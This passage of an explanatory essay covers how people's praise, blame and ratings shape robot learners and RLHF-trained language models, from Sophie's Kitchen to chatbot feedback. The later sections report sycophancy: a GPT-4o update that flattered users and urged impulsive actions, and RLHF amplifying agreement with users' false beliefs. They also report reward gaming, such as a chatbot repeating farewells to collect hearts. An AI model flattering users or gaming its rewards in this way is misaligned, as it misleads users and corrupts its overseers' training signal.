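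The benefit also seems to extend to a physical robot. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes an experiment by Suay and Chernova in which a person taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sort objects. The trainer watched through a webcam and used an on-screen interface to send either rewards alone or rewards and guidance. The researchers tested both types of feedback with a small and a large set of states. Guidance significantly reduced the learning time and the number of states the robot explored.

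None of this shows how much of the original surplus of praise was guidance. A hint about the next move gives Sophie new information, so it should speed up learning even if nobody had ever misused the reward slider. Measuring that would require comparing the share of positive rewards with and without the hint channel. If guidance had been inflating the praise, the share should fall when hints have their own button. Thomaz's conclusions about the guidance experiments concern learning performance, not the balance of rewards.

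This comparison would also complement the encouragement experiment. A trainer who can send a reward to the robot itself might use it to mean "well done anyway", which is encouragement, or "yes, go on, that way", which is a hint. Trainers who already had a button for hints would be less likely to use a separate encouragement button to give them.

### Looking before acting

People also need to know when a hint would help the learner. MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, recommends that a learner show people what it is about to do, because they adjust their rewards as their understanding of the learner changes. Thomaz tested one way of doing this in an online version of the game. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action whose value was within a small margin of the highest. A series of glances, rather than just one, meant that no single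 action clearly had the highest value.

Thomaz compared the timing of guidance between players who saw this behaviour and players who didn't. She called Sophie's uncertainty low when she had three choices or fewer and high when she had three or more, so situations with exactly three choices fall into both classes. Subtracting the overlap gives three separate groups:

| Choices Sophie was considering | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
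|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three | 64% | 52% |
| Exactly three | 21% | 27% |
| More than three | 15% | 21% |

Players who saw Sophie look around gave a smaller share of their guidance when she was fairly certain (t(51) = −2.22, p = 0.015) and a larger share when she was uncertain (t(51) = 1.96, p = 0.027). Both tests are one-tailed, and the second would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-tailed test.

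The players may have been responding to the length of Sophie's pauses as much as to the information in her gaze. With the gaze, she spent one second on each object and so paused longest when she was least certain, whereas without it her pauses were all the same length. Testing a version in which she paused for varying times without looking at anything would distinguish the two effects. The difference matters little to a designer, because either way people gave more of their help when Sophie needed it.

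In an experiment with the robot Leonardo, people checked what it had learned less often when it was more responsive. Participants taught the robot the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half the participants, the robot followed their pointing with its eyes, nodded, and shrugged when it was confused. For the others, it made only the movements the task required and answered direct questions. Participants with the unresponsive robot asked it to point to a button 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for those with the responsive one (p = 0.015).

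The responsive group also finished sooner on average, in 105 seconds against 176, but with only nine people in each group the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.082). Among sessions with at least two errors, the difference was larger and significant (112 seconds against 293, p = 0.008). That comparison is less reliable than its p-value suggests, because the robot's behaviour could affect how many errors occurred and therefore which sessions were included. Nobody sent numerical rewards in this task, but it does show people spending effort to find out whether a silent robot has understood them. Sophie's first trainers had no way to ask her that.

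### A robot that takes back its last move

The original Sophie didn't visibly react to blame. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal propose that positive feedback such as "good" means that the last action was right, while negative feedback such as "no" means both that it was wrong and that the learner should now do something about it.

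Thomaz built the second meaning into Sophie as an "undo" response. At each step, the program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the last reward was below −0.25 and whether Sophie can reverse her last action.
2. If both are true, her next action is the reverse of the last one. She turns back, puts down what she picked up, or picks up what she put down.
3. If not, she picks an action at random, favouring those with higher entries.
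4. She carries out the action and pauses so that the trainer can respond.
5. The program updates the table with the usual Q-learning formula.

Blame therefore still lowers the value of the action, but it now also determines Sophie's next move. Actions that use one object on another have no reverse, since Sophie can't, for example, take the eggs out of the batter. Four of the recipe's 28 actions are of this kind.

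Suppose Sophie has turned to the oven with the spoon and the trainer sends −0.5. In the original version, if the oven is empty, she can turn back to the shelf, keep turning to the table, or put the spoon in the oven, which is a disaster that ends the attempt. If the entries for these moves are equal, each has a one-in-three chance. With undo, she always turns back to the shelf, and the trainer sees her respond to the feedback.

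Thomaz recruited 97 non-experts online. Each trained one of the two versions of Sophie until they thought she could bake the cake alone, then pressed a button to test her and received a score.

| Average per session | Ordinary Sophie | Sophie with undo | Reduction | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% | < 0.001 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.40 | 3.87 | 40% | < 0.001 |
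| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | 13% | 0.01 |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.9 | 164.9 | 21% | 0.01 |
| Actions in total | 255.7 | 224.2 | 12% | 0.095 |

The evidence for fewer failures is strong (t = −3.77), and the result would still be significant with a two-tailed test and a correction for testing five measures. Nearly all of the reduction came before the first successful cake, because both versions averaged only about half a failure after it.

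The effect on the total number of actions is weak (t = −1.32), and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.19. The averages suggest that longer training after the first cake offset some of the gain. Sophie with undo needed 44 fewer actions to reach that cake, but her trainers then continued for about 59 actions, compared with 47 for the ordinary version. Players decided when to stop, so the total depends on their patience and caution as well as on how fast Sophie learned.

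For a robot that can break things, having fewer failures may matter more than taking fewer actions. Undo helps when the trainer objects one step before a disaster, while Sophie is still holding the spoon, but it can't reverse a disaster that has already happened.

The rule also has some awkward cases. If a trainer sends −0.2, Sophie carries on as before because the reward is above the threshold. If a scolding arrives one move late, Sophie reverses a move that may have been good, and if the trainer scolds her again for turning back, she returns to the oven.

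A generous trainer can create a new positive circuit. Suppose she sends −0.5 when Sophie turns to the oven, then +1 when Sophie turns back, because she is pleased that Sophie listened. With the kitchen's discount factor of 0.75, the round trip is worth −0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = +0.25, so Sophie gains by turning to the oven and back. This happens whenever the praise is more than a third larger than the scolding, if we ignore the kitchen's small penalty for each move.

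### Did trainers stop giving up on blame?

Undo changes both the algorithm, because blame now selects the next action, and the interface, because the trainer sees her blame take effect. Either change could have reduced the failures. Testing both versions with a simulated trainer who gives the same feedback would show how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm alone. That share could be large when Sophie is at the oven with the spoon in her hand. The interface change could help only by encouraging the trainer to scold more mistakes or to keep scolding for longer.

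That second route is the one that matters for the frustration explanation, that people dropped negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them. If it is right, trainers should have given more negative rewards to the version that reacted. Thomaz reports failures, states and actions for the two versions, but not the balance of positive and negative rewards. MacQuarrie writes that undo helped participants feel that Sophie wasn't ignoring their negative rewards. This fits the explanation, but participants could have felt that way and still given the same mix of rewards.

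The encouragement channel and undo would together make a good test, because the two explanations predict opposite patterns:

| If the surplus of praise comes from | A channel for encouragement should | Undo should |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the robot | Reduce the surplus | Leave it about the same |
| Giving up on blame | Leave it about the same | Reduce the surplus |

The more even rewards in the encouragement experiment support the first row, although some of the praise that moved may have been honest. The published comparison omits half of the second column, and a simple count of rewards wouldn't quite supply it. Suppose ordinary Sophie makes 50 bad moves and the trainer scolds 60% of them, giving 30 negative rewards. With undo, Sophie makes only 30 bad moves and the trainer scolds 80% of them, giving 24. If the trainer also gives 70 positive rewards in each case, the positive share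 rises from 70% to about 74%, even though the trainer has become more willing to punish. It would be more useful to measure the share of bad moves that trainers scold, early and late in the session.

If trainers gave more negative rewards to the reacting version, that wouldn't completely settle the matter either. Once people discover that a negative reward sends Sophie back, they may use it to guide her, regardless of how they had felt about punishing her before.

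Undo also doesn't address encouragement, because only blame triggers an undo. If a trainer praises Sophie at the oven out of sympathy, Sophie still becomes more likely to turn there again. Nor does undo help a trainer who withholds blame because she dislikes scolding, unless she finds it easier to say "no" when it means "go back" than when it sounds like a punishment.

Thomaz programmed the robot Leonardo to respond to blame differently, by letting the teacher correct the attempt. After demonstrating a task, the robot leans forward with its ears up to ask for feedback. If the teacher says "good", the program increases its confidence in its current hypothesis about the task. If the teacher says "not quite", the robot waits for the teacher to lead it through the remaining steps, and the program stores the completed version as a new example of how to do the task. The teacher can therefore show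 the robot what to do instead of repeating "no". This approach suits a teacher who is present and knows the steps, but undo is more suitable when the learner has to try again by itself.

### Praise and blame for the next move

Undo repairs a bad move afterward, but a trainer who knew what the learner was about to do could object beforehand. Some people already try to object early. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues let people speak freely to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. They found that people didn't wait for the robot to finish an action before commenting, and that the comments varied with how it had performed earlier.

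Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, redesigned TAMER to use such comments. They compare the comments to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street. The child hasn't done anything wrong yet, and the shout is about what the child seems to intend. They had noticed that when Nexi, a robot Knox had trained to move around people, chose a bad action, it lost considerable time getting back to where it had been. Preventing the action would therefore save more time than the action itself took.

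In the prototype, Nexi says the name of its next planned action, such as "left", while it is still carrying out the current one. The trainer has four buttons. Two send positive and negative feedback on what the robot is doing or has just done, and two send positive and negative feedback on what it has announced. The program then handles the two kinds separately:

1. It keeps one record of recent actions and another of recent announcements.
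2. When a signal arrives, it credits the signal to the entries in the matching record, allowing for the trainer's reaction time.
3. For an announcement, it stores the state in which it expects to be, the action it plans to take there, and the credited reward.
4. It adds both kinds of example to the same set of data and learns to predict the trainer's reward from all of them.

If the trainer objects to "left", the robot can learn that turning left would be wrong in the coming state without turning left there. Knox and colleagues expected this to be a powerful improvement over ordinary TAMER, but they presented it as a prototype and had not yet compared the two in an experiment.

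The idea could be particularly helpful with encouraging trainers, although its designers had a different problem in mind. If Sophie announced, while turning to the oven with the spoon, that she would turn back next, a trainer who wanted to say "never mind, keep going" could press the button for the announced action. Encouragement that would mislead an ordinary learner would then teach Sophie to turn back, as she should. If Sophie announced instead that she would put the spoon in the oven, a trainer who had just felt sorry for her would have an obvious reason to press the negative button.

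Trainers might not choose the right pair of buttons, because the robot carries out one action while announcing another, and they have perhaps a second or two to judge both. Knox and colleagues planned to replace the spoken announcements with movements of the eyes, head and torso, and later to use a single input in which the pitch and loudness of the trainer's voice would show which action she meant. A single input would be easier to use, but the program would again have to infer which action a message was about.

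SPARC, a method developed by Senft and colleagues, lets trainers correct the learner's actions directly. A correction specifies which action the learner should take, so there is no score for trainers to inflate out of sympathy. Correcting also requires more knowledge, because trainers must be able to name a better action. Trainers who want to encourage a struggling robot would still need a separate way to do so, since they can't do it through corrections.

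## Comparisons and thumbs-up ratings for language models

A person who only says which of two outputs is better has no score to inflate. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often collect human judgements this way, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict the raters' choices. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Comparisons remove the effect of encouragement if the rater is equally generous to both answers, but not if she is more generous to one.

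### What cancels and what doesn't

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the standard model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model. If a rater privately gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b, the probability that she prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

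If the rater adds the same bonus k to both answers, the difference is (a + k) − (b + k) = a − b, so her choices stay the same. A rater who is generous to the model in general, perhaps because she thinks it does well for a machine, therefore does not distort the comparisons.

A bonus given to only one answer doesn't cancel out in the comparison. Suppose the better answer is a short, correct solution worth 2, and the weaker one, worth 1, is a long, careful attempt that ends in a mistake. The rater prefers the weaker answer 27% of the time. If she adds 1.5 for effort, its score rises to 2.5 and she prefers it 62% of the time. The reward model learns only from her choices, so it will score the weaker answer about 0.5 above the better one instead of 1 below it.

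Collecting more comparisons won't fix this if most raters share the habit, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about raters whose judgement shifts under stress, though as a hypothesis, without data on how often this happens. In the example, if 40% of raters add the bonus, the weaker answer wins 41% of comparisons. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.36. The ranking reverses once about 65% of raters add the bonus.

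Training can then exaggerate the error. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's learned score and β (beta) sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model starts equally likely to give either answer, and β is 4. With honest comparisons, it ends up giving the weaker answer 2% of the time. With the bonus for effort, it gives that answer 88% of the time, although raters preferred it in only 62% of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues studied raters who favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, but the same calculation applies to any bonus for one kind of answer.

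Positive circuits are not a concern for a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, because it has no loop to repeat. They can still trap a robot that learns from comparisons in an episodic task, because a constant added to the reward for every step matters in such a task, and comparisons between equally long paths can't reveal that constant.

### Changing how people compare

If people don't compare outputs in the way the algorithm assumes, designers can try to change how people compare them instead of changing the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Stone and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Knox and Stone had earlier introduced TAMER.

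Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid. The van usually lost 1 point per move, gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these values before they started.

The researchers tried to get people to follow one of two rules, partial return or regret. Partial return counts only the points the van has collected so far, while regret measures how far its path falls short of the best possible decisions. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination can have the higher partial return, but a van that heads straight for the destination has the lower regret.

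In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one of the rules. The percentages below are the shares of choices that agreed with the rule, first in the control group and then in the steered group.

| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the calculated figure for each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
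| Teaching people to calculate the figure and choose by it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| The same teaching, followed by choices in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing participants the figure had a large effect even though nobody told them to use it. However, the designer can show it only if they already know the true rewards, which RLHF is meant to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat the method as a proof of concept.

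Teaching is more practical, though it roughly doubled the length of the session. The groups that were taught also saw a question worded to match the teaching, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the wording may explain some of the effect. In the new game, which had a spaceship and different rewards, only the teaching on partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate after learning two games. Participants in that group reported more difficulty focusing, but their average was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

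Changing the question takes the least effort and had the weakest effect. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" increased agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points (p = 0.016). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no detectable effect on agreement with regret (p = 0.71), possibly because people already followed that rule in about 70% of their choices. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the van to random places, neither new question significantly increased agreement with its intended rule.

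These p-values probably overstate the certainty of the smaller effects, because the tests treat hundreds of choices by nine or ten people as separate samples. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment, mostly to ensure that the rest understood the game and were paying attention.

The changes mostly helped the learner too. Reward functions learned from the steered groups' choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control groups'. The clearest exception was the group that had learned to use partial return in the original game. Its choices matched the rule well but produced poor reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial return, including the problem of the unknown constant. To help with that problem, they had included one path that ended early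 in 72 of the 500 pairs.

### What this implies for encouragement

The van experiments did not test encouragement, because participants compared recorded paths and had no learner to help. The researchers also excluded anyone who preferred a path that ended in hitting a sheep to one that didn't. This is a sensible check for inattention, but it would also have excluded a participant who favoured a failed attempt out of sympathy.

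Still, the results give some reason to think that designers could train raters to set encouragement aside. People who had learned to choose by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7 but followed it in about three quarters of their choices, so they could evidently apply a standard they only partly shared. A rater who likes to reward effort might do the same after practising on examples in which the answer that shows more effort is wrong.

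The training wouldn't have to eliminate the bonus. If it halved the bonus for effort in the earlier example, from 1.5 to 0.75, raters would prefer the weaker answer 44% of the time, so the reward model would again rank the two answers correctly. Asking raters "Which answer is more accurate?" might also help, but the van experiments suggest that designers shouldn't rely on wording alone.

Another possibility is to give raters a separate place for encouragement, like the motivation channel for Sophie's trainers. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that pairwise comparison is a very limited way to give feedback. A rater who can only choose A or B has to express her whole opinion of both answers in that choice.

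### Thumbs, hearts and an overly agreeable chatbot

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the rater's generosity doesn't cancel out as it can when two answers are compared, but the training method can remove some of it. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that GRPO, a common training algorithm, normalises rewards, which approximately removes a shift affecting all of them. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports much better results from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels after adding a correction that shifts the rewards. Neither method removes a bonus that users give only to certain kinds of answers.

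On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

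Before the release, the few users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings. The account is still good evidence that users' approval depends on more than how useful or accurate they think an answer is.

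These users were approving of answers they liked rather than encouraging a learner that was doing badly, so their ratings are not evidence of motivational feedback. For example, a person who presses thumbs-up because a chatbot praised her business plan is responding to encouragement she received.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart reactions that people gave to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, and people often used a heart to end a conversation warmly. Such a heart could mean "thank you for all of this" or just "goodbye". But the reward model learned to predict hearts for individual messages, so it treated the user's feelings about the whole conversation as a rating of the last message.

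The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a test with real users, the version with a hearts weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without hearts, though the 0.1 version lost little helpfulness. The predicted hearts also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

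When hearts carried too much weight, the chatbot began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted more hearts. The robots in the maze similarly collected praise instead of going to the water. The chatbot learned this behavior instead of becoming more useful, even though the people giving hearts may have been sincere.

### Looking for encouragement in ratings

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate encouragement in people's ratings of AI systems, though some measure other influences. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its labelling errors. This is a form of leniency, but it more likely came from trust in the labels than from a wish to encourage. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators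 reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Ratings clearly reflect more than stable preferences, but inconsistency could come from confusion or haste as easily as from kindness.

There is better evidence that people change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Across five experiments, people who knew that their choices would train an AI chose differently in order to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. They continued to choose this way in a later session, after learning that their choices would no longer train anything.

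In a 2025 follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman and colleagues found that people training an AI rejected unfair offers even though they could have earned more money by accepting them. This shows that a belief about the learner can alter the training data. Knox and colleagues did not detect such an effect when they compared how often people gave feedback to the Tetris program. A similar experiment could test for encouragement by telling only half of the raters that the model is a struggling beginner, then comparing how often each half prefers a laborious wrong answer to a short correct one.
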